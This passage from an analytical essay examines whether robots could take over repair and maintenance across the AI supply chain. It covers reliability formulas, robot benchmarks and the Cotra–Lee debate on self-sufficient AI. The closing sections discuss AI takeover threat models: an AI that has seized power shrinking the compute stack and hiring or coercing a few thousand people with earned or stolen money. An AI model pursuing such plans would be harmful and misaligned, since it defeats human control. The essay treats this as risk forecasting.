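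The chip row is the least reliable. The official job description in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* includes loading furnaces and sawing ingots, so it mostly describes people who process material rather than repair the tools. Most of the world's fabs are also outside the United States. The market is growing. WageDex calculates that these technicians' median pay rose 35% between 2019 and 2025, compared with 24.5% for the median occupation, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects their number to grow 11% between 2024 and 2034. But even if both the workforce and its pay doubled, the robot maker would still need more than six years to earn back its billion.

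Repair as a whole is a large market. The Bureau counts 6.1 million Americans in installation, maintenance and repair, with total pay of about $385 billion a year, more than half of the $682 billion paid to everyone who transports people or moves goods. Repair is unattractive to robot makers mainly because the work is so varied. A material mover may spend most of the day lifting and carrying, while a mechanic does many different jobs, each with its own parts and tools.

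An example with invented shares of working time shows how much this matters. If material movers spent 60% of their time lifting and carrying, a robot that did half of that work would save $37 billion a year. If the country's 439,640 industrial machinery mechanics spent 2% of their time replacing one type of pump, a robot that did half of that work would save $300 million a year.

The formula can also overstate how much a robot saves. In the formula, savings rise smoothly with a, but an employer cannot always cut staff in small steps. If a data center has only one technician on the night shift, a robot that does 80% of the repairs may not save a salary, but a warehouse with 500 pickers can turn almost any improvement into fewer hires.

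### How reliable it has to be

Suppose that each success saves an amount c and each failure causes a loss L. If the robot succeeds with probability p, its average gain per attempt is p × c − (1 − p) × L. That is positive only if:

p > L / (L + c)

In an example with invented figures, a robot saves 50 cents of labor for each parcel it handles correctly and causes a $10 loss for each one it crushes or misplaces. It needs 20 good parcels to make up for a bad one, so it saves money only if it succeeds more than about 95.2% of the time. In a second invented example, a successful repair saves $50 of a technician's time, but a botched one takes down a server rack and costs $50,000. The robot then needs 1,000 good repairs to make up for a bad one, so it has to succeed more than about 99.9% of the time.

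The humanoid that Google DeepMind tested at Mercedes-Benz succeeded 96% of the time. Given these figures, a robot with the same success rate would earn 8 cents per parcel but lose about $1,950 per repair.

The higher threshold is also much harder to verify. To be 95% confident that a robot succeeds more than 99.9% of the time, a buyer would need to see it complete about 3,000 repairs without a failure. For the parcel robot, about 60 successes in a row would be enough.

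The threshold is much lower for a robot that detects its own mistakes. Suppose the robot stops in time in 99 out of 100 failed repairs and calls a technician, which costs $100, and takes down the rack in the other one. The average failure then costs about $600, and the threshold falls to 92%. Detecting when to stop can therefore be worth more to a robot maker than a somewhat better success rate, which may be why Amazon's picking robot calls for human help when it encounters an item it cannot move.

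The formula also compares the robot with a person who never fails. If a technician fails at a share q of the repairs, with the same loss per failure, the threshold becomes L × (1 − q) / (L + c). At q = 1%, the rack robot needs a 98.9% success rate. When failures are this expensive and the labor saving is this small, the robot has to be almost as reliable as the person it replaces. That explains why Lam Research advertises its Dextro robot partly by citing how often people tighten bolts wrongly.

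Low-risk work can also fail the test if c is tiny. A lost lunch costs little, for example, but delivering one doesn't save much either. In the Cotra and Lee debate, Lee recalls visiting a university campus where wheeled robots from the company Starship were delivering lunches. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. Six years later the company was much bigger, but its robots were still not everywhere. Lee couldn't say exactly why, but he suspected a combination of thin profit margins, unfinished engineering and the human labor needed to maintain the robots.

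### What the formulas leave out

Robots that learn from experience need far more practice than data center repairs provide. Amazon's stowing robot made more than 500,000 stows in a working warehouse. At the failure rate that Alibaba reported, a data center with 100,000 server links would have about 700 failed links a year, so it would need more than 700 years to produce as many repairs. A company can create practice repairs faster by unplugging working cables on a test rack, but it has to know which faults to imitate.

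China's grid companies are better placed than most infrastructure owners. Wang Yongli, the energy researcher who expects grid robots to start with patrols, told Yicai that utilities combine valuable tasks, a place to keep training robots and the ability to copy a solution many times. They have data from real equipment, written procedures and safety limits. He doubts that the grid is the easiest industry for robots to enter, but thinks it may be one of the best at turning demonstrations into lasting work. Utilities used to give robot makers a specification and check the finished product against it. Under its September agreement with Unitree, China Southern is supposed to help develop the technology and write the standards.

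This kind of data also protects companies that already have it from competitors. The Bamboo Works, which covers Chinese businesses, reports that makers of specialized robots for power, mining and nuclear sites have data that would be hard to replicate quickly. Makers of general-purpose robots have better AI and larger factories but know less about the sites, so the two groups have started to work together. For example, Unitree and the mining equipment maker Citic Heavy Industries are developing an explosion-proof robot dog.

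Uniform surroundings let a company spread one development cost over many sites. According to The Bamboo Works, mining, oil and gas, and railways are well behind the power industry in buying such robots because of cost and because their sites are less standardized. Driverless trucks have spread in mining, though, where the mine's owner could make the surroundings predictable. A mine's conveyors, mills and tunnels differ more from site to site, which splits one large market into many small ones.

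Cheaper robots solve only part of this problem. Unitree's average price for a humanoid fell 72%, from 593,400 yuan in 2023 to 167,600 yuan (about $24,000) in the first nine months of 2025, but the cost of teaching the robot to work safely in a particular substation may not have fallen too.

Safety rules can help or hurt a robot's commercial prospects. If a rule keeps people away from live equipment, a robot that can work there becomes more valuable. But a robot that moves around among people needs more testing than one in a fenced area, and its maker must pay for that testing before it sells anything. According to Yicai, one wrong movement during live-line work could endanger both equipment and people. Chinese policy therefore prioritizes research on fault tolerance and emergency braking, along with durability and the ability to cope with unfamiliar conditions.

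The most important omission is the value of avoided downtime, which can make a small labor market worth serving. In his newsletter, Import AI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark discusses an estimate by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel reasons that if one Nvidia H100 GPU could do the work of a human software engineer, it should rent for more than $250,000 a year, 15 times its market price when he wrote.

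A hypothetical data center has 100,000 such GPUs and 100 operating staff earning the average US wage of $69,770. With the same shares as in the table, a robot would save about $700,000 of labor a year. If it also repaired servers faster and kept the GPUs running 0.1% more of the time, the extra running time would be worth $1.7 million at the market price, or $25 million at Patel's price.

Expensive computing also raises the cost of mistakes. A rack of 72 GPUs would earn about $49,000 a day at Patel's price, so a one-day outage would lose about as much as the $50,000 loss in the second example. At the market price, losing that much would take 15 days. As AI becomes more useful, data center owners will have more reason both to want repair robots and to be careful with them.

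### Buyers who pay anyway

Some companies already pay for robots that do infrastructure work, even though few people do that work. State Grid's planned order is the largest example. Its robot dogs fit the labor formula, but its live-line humanoids don't. Each humanoid would cost more than a US line repairer earns in seven years, and Chinese repairers earn less. Worker safety, fewer outages and state policy have to justify the rest of the cost.

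Lam's Dextro is a more commercial exception and could save 50 to 150 hours of downtime a month. If an hour of chamber time were worth $1,000, the robot would save $0.6 million to $1.8 million a year, or 10 to 30 times what a chip technician earns. The $1,000 is an invented figure, far below the value of a bottleneck tool's hourly output. Lam also probably spent less on development than an outsider would have, because it designed the chambers. Other repair robots may well come from equipment makers for the same reasons.

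Data center owners such as Meta are another exception. Wilkins (2026), in *As If There Was Any Question About Data Centers*, treats Meta's robot trials as further evidence that data centers create few jobs. If so, cutting wages is a weak reason for the trials, and speeding up repairs or making up for the shortage of technicians is a better one. A trial is also a small commitment, because Meta can stop it before paying for a whole fleet.

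The cost of downtime could explain almost any robot purchase after the fact, since outsiders rarely know how much an idle machine costs its owner. The explanation can still be tested, because it implies that repair robots should appear first where downtime is very expensive and equipment is much the same from site to site. Fabs and data centers should therefore get them before mines and storm-damaged power lines, and so far they have.

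### AI and chip companies that invest in robots

An AI company might pay for robots that nobody else would, because the robots would give it more computing power. Several AI and chip companies announced such investments in 2025 and 2026, but far fewer have robots in use.

SoftBank, the Japanese investment group that owns the chip designer Arm, has committed the most money. In October 2025 it agreed to buy the robotics business of the Swiss company ABB for about $5.4 billion. SoftBank's *Acquisition of ABB Ltd's Robotics Business* presents the deal as part of a strategy that covers AI chips, robots, data centers and energy. ABB was already a major supplier of factory robots. Its robotics business mostly serves ordinary factories, though Meta is testing ABB machines at its data center in Ohio.

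SoftBank's most relevant project is still a plan. *SoftBank is creating a robotics company that builds data centers*, from the Observatorio Global at UDLAP, a Mexican university, describes a new company, Roze AI, that would use autonomous robots to make data center construction in the United States more efficient. Doolpa's *SoftBank to Spin Out Roze AI in $100B U.S. IPO*, which credits the Financial Times, adds that Roze would combine ABB's robots with the chip designer Ampere and the data center investor DigitalBridge. SoftBank hoped to take it public as early as the second half of 2026, at a value of about $100 billion. That valuation reflects what SoftBank thinks investors might pay and is little evidence of what the robots can do.

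In August 2026 SoftBank also put $200 million into Gravis Robotics, a Swiss company whose software lets ordinary excavators work without a driver. ServerNews' *SoftBank дала $200 млн на ускорение оснащения экскаваторов автономным ИИ-управлением* (2026) calls the investment the largest Series A, or first major funding round, ever for a construction robotics startup. Bedrock Robotics also automated digging first. The task suits a robot for the same reasons: it takes up much of an operator's day, and a badly filled bucket does almost no harm.

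Nvidia and its manufacturing partner Foxconn want to use robots to build AI servers. In October 2025, Foxconn announced that it would bring humanoid robots to its new Houston factory, which makes servers for Nvidia. Its chairman said the following month that they would start within months. Foxconn had been training humanoids to pick and place objects, insert cables and do assembly work. Inserting cables is close to what data center technicians do, but a factory can put every server in the same position and test it before anyone depends on it.

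Tesla and OpenAI were at earlier stages. Tesla has long promised to use its Optimus humanoids in its own factories, which make cars as well as large batteries for data centers and utilities. In January 2026 its chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors that the robots were not yet doing a significant amount of work there. OpenAI has rebuilt its robotics team, and that same month it asked US manufacturers for proposals to supply parts for robots and data centers. The request did not commit OpenAI to using robots in its data centers.

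Hyperscale Data, a much smaller company, has the most direct plan. It wants to put humanoids in its own data center in Michigan, as ServerNews' *Hyperscale Data откроет «школу» для роботов-гуманоидов в собственном ЦОД* (2026) reported in June. A subsidiary was due to start producing the first 30 robots in the third quarter of 2026. The title calls the site a "school" for the robots, so they would presumably be there to learn at first.

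Like Roze and Gravis, some robots already working for AI companies add capacity. The pile drivers that Ticong describes at the solar site for Meta's Hyperion data center are one of the clearest examples. Investors can see the return on a data center that opens three months early more easily than the return on a repair that might be needed in three years.

### Would AI companies automate the stack themselves?

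If ordinary robot makers neglect repair, AI companies could automate it themselves. Cotra argues in a footnote to *Self-sufficient AI* that if other parts of the stack are slow to automate, AI companies "can try to vertically integrate", which means taking over work their suppliers do now. She points out that these companies already automate as much of their own research as they can, and that the industry has a culture of adopting new technology and faces little consumer regulation. She expects that by the time AI can do everything self-sufficiency requires, earlier systems will have automated much of the stack, so the latest ones would be quick to install.

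The formulas give her argument some support. A supplier that sells a repair robot earns part of what the robot saves in wages and downtime. An AI company that owns the whole chain would also gain from every extra chip it could make and run, so it might pay for a robot that no supplier would develop. The money is also available, since SoftBank's price for ABB's robotics business was more than five times the development cost in the table.

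According to Clark, Patel similarly expects robots to eventually take over so much of the computing supply chain that the price of computing falls close to the cost of raw materials and tools. This would happen well into a period of rapid AI progress, after high prices had made the investment attractive.

But vertical integration has not yet reached the hardest physical work. In their debate, Cotra mentions that Google designs its own AI chips while TSMC remains the bottleneck for making them. An AI company that buys a robot company does not gain the know-how to run a fab, and it would find the specialists who have data from the equipment as hard to copy as any other newcomer would. Her point about light regulation fits data centers and fabs quite well, but an AI company that wanted to automate a transmission network would usually need the agreement of a regulated utility. It could avoid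 much of the grid by building its own power plants, but it would then have to repair the turbines.

Lee objects that companies will probably automate only 95 to 99% of a job with cheap, specialized robots, pay a person to do the rest, and then expand the whole system. The table's chip row shows why that could be profitable. Robots that did 95% of the task would save about $360 million a year. Automating the last 5%, which self-sufficient AI would require, would add only $19 million to that and would probably be the hardest part.

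The shortage of workers for new fabs is a strong reason to automate most of the work, but a weaker reason to automate all of it. A company that cannot find 1,000 technicians for a new fab may still find 50, and it can afford to pay them very well. Commercial pressure alone could therefore greatly reduce the number of people in the stack but leave a few who are still essential. An AI company would need another reason to pay for replacing them, such as speed, secrecy or the risk of a strike.

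## Whether general-purpose robots could take over repair work

Robot makers' choice of tasks would matter much less if their robots could easily switch to other tasks. A general-purpose robot that had learned to move boxes and fold laundry might also learn to replace a coolant pump. Nobody would then have to develop a robot just for replacing pumps, when the market is too small to cover the cost of developing one.

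Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, makes the fullest argument that general-purpose robots could take over repair work. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) assumes that companies have already built artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means an AI that can do the work people can do at a competitive cost. He wrote in August 2026 that existing systems were not close to this. His analysis therefore covers what robots could do if a much better AI controlled them, but not when that AI will arrive.

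### From remote work to robots

AGI in this sense could do any job that a person does through a computer. Binder argues that these jobs require real-time control, spatial reasoning and a sense of how objects move, so an AI that had mastered them all could learn to operate machines too. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and similar equipment to build underwater structures and perform surgery. The hardware was good enough for skilled physical work, but every machine needed a skilled operator, so using one only made sense where a person could not be present.

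If AI replaced the operator, general-purpose machines could quickly pay for themselves. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker earns back its price in 1,000 hours, or six weeks of running day and night. A repair robot would spend much of its time idle between breakdowns. At two hours of work a day, it would take about 16 months to earn back its price, which is still a good return.

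On this view, robot makers focus on handling parcels rather than repairing pumps because today's software can handle parcels, and better software would let robots do the other jobs too. Binder gives the same reason for the lack of a general construction robot, which would sit idle without a controller smart enough to run it.

### The jobs in an economy that copies itself

To find out what work robots would have to take over, Binder imagines an economy with no human workers that uses all its output to make more of itself. The first part of his series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, models this economy with US input-output tables, in which the government records what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. In simplified form, the model is:

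x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists the output of every industry. Ax is what the industries use up in production, such as the steel in a machine. Dx is the equipment needed to replace what wears out, and gKx is the new equipment the industries need to grow at rate g. Binder adds the robots and computers that replace workers, and sets household consumption and exports to zero.

The solution gives the fastest growth the economy can sustain, a doubling roughly every year, and the mix of industries that achieves it. Construction rises from 4.7% of output to 19.5%, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%. Most consumer services disappear, so growth in this economy doesn't depend on whether robots can wait tables or teach.

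Binder then works out which occupations those industries would need and breaks each occupation into tasks using O*NET, a US government database of what workers do. He weights each task by the number of people who perform it and sorts the tasks by what a machine would need in order to do them.

| What the task requires | Share of labor |
|---|---|
| Nothing physical (the task is unnecessary or a remote worker could do it) | About 53% |
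| Operating a vehicle or machine | 6% |
| Looking, measuring or reading instruments | 8% |
| Movement and manual dexterity | 33% |

The driving and measuring rows roughly match the machine operation and inspection that companies have begun to automate. Scheduled maintenance and unplanned repair fall mostly in the last row.

Binder attributes half of that manual work to factory jobs, 32% to outdoor field jobs, and 18% to maintenance and repair jobs. He expects factories to be the easiest to automate because their owners can design variation out of the process. Repair is among the hardest, since breakdowns are not routine and the mechanic has to work around whatever is already there.

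He also estimates that installation, maintenance and repair tasks make up about 6% of all labor. This is much lower than 18% mainly because the 18% is a share of manual work alone. Manual work is a third of the total, and 18% of 33% is 5.9%. The close match is partly luck, because the 18% is based on workers' occupations and the 6% is based on tasks. When a factory worker clears a jammed machine, for example, the task can count toward the 6% even though the worker's occupation is outside the 18%.

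Leaving even six percent of the labor undone can stop everything else, as a jammed conveyor would at an otherwise automated mine.

### The repairs Binder is least sure about

Binder thinks roughly humanoid robots could probably do most installation and repair. He treats finding the fault as a mental task, which AGI could do by definition. This leaves open whether a machine can reach the broken part and work on it. He does not assess each repair separately because the tasks vary too much, so his conclusion rests on a general judgment about robot bodies.

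Two of the three kinds of work that worry Binder most are handling flexible materials and doing forceful work in place. A cable or hose has no fixed shape, and its movement is hard to predict. Even in factories, where machines cut, strip and crimp wires, people still route the wires through a harness by hand. In forceful work, a free-standing robot can push itself away from a stuck bolt. A person braced against something firm can push about three times harder than an unbraced person, and Binder suggests that a robot could clamp itself to something heavy.

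Binder thinks work done by feel is the hardest of the three to automate. A technician can find a connector behind a flange or a screw at the back of a cabinet without seeing it, but today's grippers have almost no sense of touch. Designers could avoid much of this work in new equipment, as some server makers are starting to do. Owners of older equipment might have to scrap it or keep paying people to fix it. Binder guesses that if everything had to be automated today, with AGI in control, the machines would fail at a few percent of tasks.

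### Brooks on touch

Rodney Brooks, who built humanoids at MIT and later sold thousands of factory robots, thinks the problem with hands is much more serious. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he calls the idea that humanoids will replace people at manual work within decades "pure fantasy thinking". His current company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment, but he has worked on this problem longer than most of them.

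The most common robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the 1960s. Brooks writes that nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong, robust and long-lasting enough for real industrial use, and that no human-like hand has shown much general dexterity.

The other part concerns how robots learn. Many companies train them on videos of people working or recordings of people teleoperating robots. These contain little or nothing about touch and force, though human hands have about 17,000 touch receptors. Brooks attributes AI's success with speech and images partly to engineers who first put the data into a suitable form. Speech software, for example, receives sound divided into short frames and frequency bands, a format that telephone engineers had found preserves what a listener needs. If the training data contain nothing about touch, more of the same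 data may not help.

Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson unintentionally tested this view. In 2025 he published a list of household challenges meant to be beyond existing robots, and within months Physical Intelligence had completed most of them using robots with cameras and simple grippers. Holson says in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that he "wildly underestimated" such robots. He had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force, but the company's robots had none.

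This is good evidence that vision can replace touch in some delicate tasks, but weaker evidence that a robot can do without touch where it can't see. Holson also explains that a person first teleoperates the robot through each task hundreds of times. A company can do that for a common repair, but not for every unusual failure in a power plant.

Binder replies to Brooks that most work doesn't need a human hand. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which are two rigid fingers worked by a cable. The comparison slightly overstates how crude the hook is, because the user can feel the pull of the cable through the harness. But it shows that a clever operator can do a lot with a crude hand, so a robot's poor performance today may come from its software.

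### One AI model in many robots

General AI models have recently become much better at controlling robots. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and roboticists soon found that it could operate robot arms without special training. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* that the company moved its robotics researchers to other teams in November, and attributes this to new thinking about how to build general-purpose robots. Google DeepMind is trying to move one AI model between robot bodies, according to Rogers in *Google DeepMind wants to build an AI brain*.

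O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*, cites an Nvidia study in which GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 74.8% of attempts in a simulated test, compared with 51.0% for specialized robot models. In the same article, Russ Tedrake of MIT warns that companies with robots on factory floors collect physical data about each site that general datasets cannot reproduce.

A broader study, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), connected the model to eight real robot setups, including single arms, a pair of dexterous hands, two wheeled robots and a humanoid. The model had no training or demonstrations on these robots. It received written information about the joints, cameras and safety limits, and sometimes about where to grip an object. It picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 trials, folded cloth in 2 of 4 trials on one arm, and completed 9 of 23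 navigation and search trials on a wheeled robot. It failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug.

The model switched between robot bodies fairly easily, but its success depended heavily on the task, and practice on one task carried over poorly to others. In simulation, letting the model study recorded demonstrations and write notes and code for itself raised its success on one set of humanoid tasks from 70.8% to 90.8%, but this helped less the more a task differed from the demonstrations.

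The same study suggests a way to combine general and specialized AI. On one simulated benchmark, GPT-6 Astra alone completed 15.6% of tasks, and π0.5, a small, fast model trained for those tasks, completed 6.9%. When GPT-6 Astra checked and corrected π0.5's moves before the robot made them, the two together completed 25.8%, and 54.2% when GPT-6 Astra had also studied demonstrations. Anthropic similarly found that general models mostly fail when they drive a robot's joints directly but can complete real tasks when they supervise a trained controller.

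If future robots work this way, today's commercial tasks would matter only for training the fast controller. The general model could plan a repair without any warehouse experience, but the controller would still have to learn from robots that physically handle objects. Robots that handle parcels and laundry collect very little data on repair tasks such as working on corroded valves.

GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, is much better at controlling robots than GPT-6 Astra. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports tests by the robotics company XDOF, in which a real two-armed robot attempted 16 tasks 30 times each. The average success rate rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. The new model was also the first to tie a knot in a rope and to unfold a T-shirt, after AI models had failed at these two tasks in 143 earlier attempts.

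Predictions about what general models can't do have quickly become outdated. *当GPT-6 能让机器人拿起筷子* (母, 2026) quotes Xu Huazhe, the founder of a Chinese robotics company, who in September called complex physical contact the last stronghold of specialized robot firms. In his tests, GPT-6 Astra could pick up a chopstick but failed to push an object with it, stack boxes or fold clothes. The knot tied two months later doesn't prove him wrong, but tying it involved the kind of contact he had in mind.

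Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines several benchmarks into an index. The best system's odds of outscoring a 2024 robot model doubled about every five months for two years, and have doubled about every five weeks since September. There was no measurable progress on precision tasks for a year, and then the best system's odds rose 21-fold in three months. These odds compare systems with each other, so they don't mean that robots now succeed 21 times as often.

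On real robots, the top general model fully finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in computing. Playground calculates that if the recent pace lasts another year, the best system would finish about nine in ten of these tasks, each taking about 3 minutes and costing $12. At the slower two-year pace, it would finish about a quarter of them.

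In that projection, the cost is lower only because attempts fail less often, and a failed attempt wastes only time and computing. That assumption is reasonable for a benchmark but optimistic for repair, where a failed attempt can break the equipment.

### Plugs, parts and cables

Few of these tests involve anything like a repair, and robots often perform worst on the ones that do. The sharpest contrast is in 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), which reports that GPT-6 Astra put a block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its recess in only 2 of 20. Many repairs involve fitting a part or a plug, which takes more precision than dropping a block into a bowl.

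| Repair-like task | AI and robot | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit a part onto a cart | GPT-6.2 Astra, simulated humanoid | 10 of 10 | Artificial Analysis |
| Insert a plug | GPT-6 Astra, three real setups | 0 of 11 | *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* |
| Fit a round piece into a recess | GPT-6 Astra, real arm | 2 of 20 | 机器之心 |
| Grip and reinsert a fiber connector | Model trained on about 100 demonstrations per phase, real arm | 76% | He and colleagues |
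| Insert a key | Model trained on hundreds of demonstrations, real robot | Succeeded, no rate given | Scientific American |

The perfect score comes from Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), which gave several AI models control of a simulated Unitree G1 with three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The test covered ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model practiced a task five times and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes, each with a different room, lighting and layout.

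GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored episodes, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus, fitting the part onto the cart and walking to its goal, which account for 40 of its successes. Every model succeeded at the walking task each time, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. Astra succeeded in 21 of 50 episodes on the other five tasks, which included placing a box on a shelf, loading a dish and pouring water.

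Only the cart task resembles repair. The robot had to seat the part fully and let go, much as a technician does with a server component. It succeeded in all ten trials after five practice attempts, which is impressive, but that result is consistent with a true success rate as low as about 75%. An owner who needs a 99.9% success rate would need to see far more trials.

The work may also be easier in the simulation than on a real machine. NVIDIA points out that real surfaces are not perfectly smooth and that small errors a simulator ignores can stop a robot. Its SPARR method trains a robot on assembly in simulation, then has it learn corrections on real hardware using its own camera, without human demonstrations. On assembly tasks the robot had not trained on, its success rate was nearly 75% higher in relative terms than that of a robot without the correction. This is direct evidence that skill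 at fitting parts together can transfer to new parts.

The plug tests used an older AI model than the cart test, so the cart result may be better because of improved software as well as an easier physical task. Still, GPT-6 Astra failed at these plugs eleven times in a row, which suggests that its true success rate was below about 24%. The fiber-connector robot did far better, but it had practiced that job on an uncluttered panel.

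There is less evidence on cables. The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era* lists untangling cables among the simple tasks that robots still struggle with. XDOF's knot shows that a general model can now control a loose rope at least some of the time. But handling a rope or a T-shirt doesn't show whether the model could work among crowded server cables or bend a stiff power cable into place.

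### Limits of software and limits of hands

If a skilled person can do a repair by teleoperating a robot, the robot's body is good enough and only the software is missing. By that test, existing machines already support part of Binder's case. Technicians use Lam's Dextro to tighten vacuum seals in chip factories, and line crews use remote-controlled arms to mend damaged wires. But those machines carry tools for specific jobs. The evidence for general-purpose bodies is weaker, since 1X's home robot was slow at chores even with a person guiding it, though its awkward controls may have slowed it as much as its hands did.

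Many of the recent failures come from software. In a simulation described in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, the model classified a mug as hanging on a peg because the two overlapped in the camera's view, and the mug ended up on the table. A repair robot that made the same mistake could leave a plug half inserted and report the job as done. In another simulated task, the model dropped a part on the floor, classified it as out of reach and ended the attempt.

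The model is also slow. On the real humanoid, reasoning took up about 90% of each run, and a single manipulation trial lasted more than an hour. That would be tolerable for replacing a spare server but not for stopping a coolant leak. In the essay *Robot-Use Agents*, an MIT researcher names delay and unreliability as the main limits on letting general AI models control robots, and expects developers to overcome both.

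Better software can also make up for part of what a robot's hand can't feel. With a single arm, GPT-6 Astra failed to put a flower in a vase because the only close-up camera could not see the opening. With two arms, it moved the free arm until that arm's camera could see the vase, then succeeded. A robot could look behind a flange the same way if there is room for a second arm or a small camera. Packed cabinets often don't have that room, so Brooks's point about touch still holds there.

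Other failures involved the hardware. In the same study, a dexterous hand's finger joints stalled during repeated attempts to grasp an object, and the hand reached 62°C, the stopping limit the model had set. Both of a wheeled robot's attempts to collect flowers ended when its torso overheated. Other trials ended when a robot pressed too hard on something and its safety system shut it down. Software contributed to the failures, because the model had no direct reading of the load it was putting on the joints. Even so, the objects in these trials were light, and loosening a seized pump bolt would take far more force.

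There is little public data on how long general-purpose robots run between failures. Figure reported 1,250 hours at BMW, which would be only 52 days for one robot working around the clock, and the forearm was the robot's weakest part. Binder considers strength and toughness ordinary engineering problems, since factories already use sealed robot arms that lift up to 2,300 kilograms. He is probably right about arms, but Brooks has better evidence on jointed fingers, which engineers have tried to make durable for decades.

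Self-sufficient AI might be possible even if robot hands wore out quickly. If a hand lasted 500 working hours and another robot took five hours to replace it, the fleet would spend only about 1% of its time replacing hands. But it would need a steady supply of new hands and a robot that could fit them. If it lacked either, robots working day and night would lose the use of their hands in about three weeks.

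The commercial market affects robot hardware more than it affects AI models. Home robots are weak partly because their makers care more about safety than strength. An AI company can copy better software to every compatible robot within days, but that would not make a robot built to lift plates strong enough to open a turbine. If AGI arrived while most general-purpose robots were built for homes and warehouses, someone would still have to design and manufacture stronger ones. Binder expects AGI to help with the design and the robot workforce to take several years to build up.

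## How many people would still be needed

A company can automate nearly all of a job and still need a few people for the rest, so AI's dependence on human labor may shrink gradually rather than end all at once. One way to track that change is to estimate how many people AI still needs. In the 2026 debate in Asterisk magazine, Cotra guessed that sustaining current AI systems takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agreed. Neither explained how to arrive at such a figure, and Cotra said she didn't know the real one.

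### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI, which could keep running and copying itself without people, is more likely than not within ten years. In a January 2026 essay, Cotra wrote that it might exist within five. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median forecast is 50 years, with a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee bases his forecast mainly on self-driving cars and delivery robots, which took much longer to spread than he expected. He said Waymo's software already handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, but it was very hard to predict how long reaching 99.99% would take. Once a prototype has all of a person's physical abilities, he expects another 10 to 20 years before there are 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap and easy to repair.

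Cotra suspects that software has held robots back more than hardware has. If so, better AI could make many existing robots useful at once. She also expects companies to automate physical and software work in parallel, and AI to become much more intelligent in general.

She asked Lee whether it would be right to extrapolate production if everyone agreed that the robots were good enough. He accepted this for manufacturing and cost but not for durability, because a robot that went back to the factory every week with a broken elbow motor would not be worth buying. At the pace of the first half of 2026, makers would ship about 80,000 humanoids that year. If output then doubled every year and no robot wore out, the total would pass 20 million in 2033 and 100 million in 2036, about when Cotra's ten years end. Lee's case therefore has to rest on what the robots can do and how long they last.

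Lee said a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. The jump in China's shipments in 2026 supports Cotra's forecast, although shipments overstate how much work the robots do. Cotra said she would push her forecast back if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next few years. AI control of real robot arms has recently improved rather than stagnated, but these gains are little evidence of how often a robot breaks down.

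Cotra's forecast also allows for a route without ordinary robots, in which a superintelligent AI directs laboratory research that produces tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. No such machine exists. Lee doesn't rule this route out, but thinks the technology could take decades to develop.

### From 20 million people to 20,000

Suppose that 20 million people do the work today, which is the low end of Cotra's "tens of millions". The number still needed after automation is:

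people needed = W × G × (1 − r)

Here W is the 20 million, G is the size of the AI production stack compared with today's, and r is the share of working hours that robots take over.

| Share of hours done by robots | People needed, stack at today's size | People needed, stack ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 million | 200 million |
| 95% | 1 million | 10 million |
| 99% | 200,000 | 2 million |
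| 99.9% | 20,000 | 200,000 |

Growth can offset a great deal of automation. If robots did 95% of the work while the stack grew twentyfold, running it would still take 20 million people. Lee expects something close to this. The formula probably overstates the effect of growth, since a fab that doubles its output may not need twice as many people.

An AI that had seized power could also run a smaller stack. It might shut most data centers, keeping only the newest and whatever supplied them. At a tenth of today's size and with 99% of the hours automated, the stack would need 20,000 people. It could shrink only so far, because it would still need at least one complete chip factory to make chips.

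Cotra says that whether a million, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000 people would still be needed matters a lot for judging the risk of an AI takeover. If thousands or hundreds were enough, an AI could rely on a small group of coerced or willing people. At the average US wage of $69,770, 20 million workers would cost $1.4 trillion a year, 20,000 would cost $1.4 billion, and 1,000 would cost $70 million. An AI that could earn or steal money might be able to pay 1,000 people without any government's help, and it would be much easier to recruit that many quietly than to recruit a million.

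### One person at every site

When Cotra asked whether thousands of people could be enough alongside millions of robots, Lee said no. He pointed to mining, logging, climbing telephone poles to replace fiber, and moving through crawl spaces to connect it. The people who do this work can't all live in one place, as his example of the Chilean mine shows. He wasn't sure whether millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions of people would be needed.

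His objection sets a minimum for the numbers in the table. If the 20 million people were spread evenly over 100,000 sites, each site would have 200. Automating 99% of the hours would leave enough work for two people per site, and automating 99.9% would leave enough for a fifth of a person. But keeping one person present around the clock takes about five workers, as Komatsu calculates for truck drivers, so the sites would need about 500,000 people in total. The total would reach that minimum when robots did 97.5% of the work, and further automation would not reduce it until a site could operate with nobody there.

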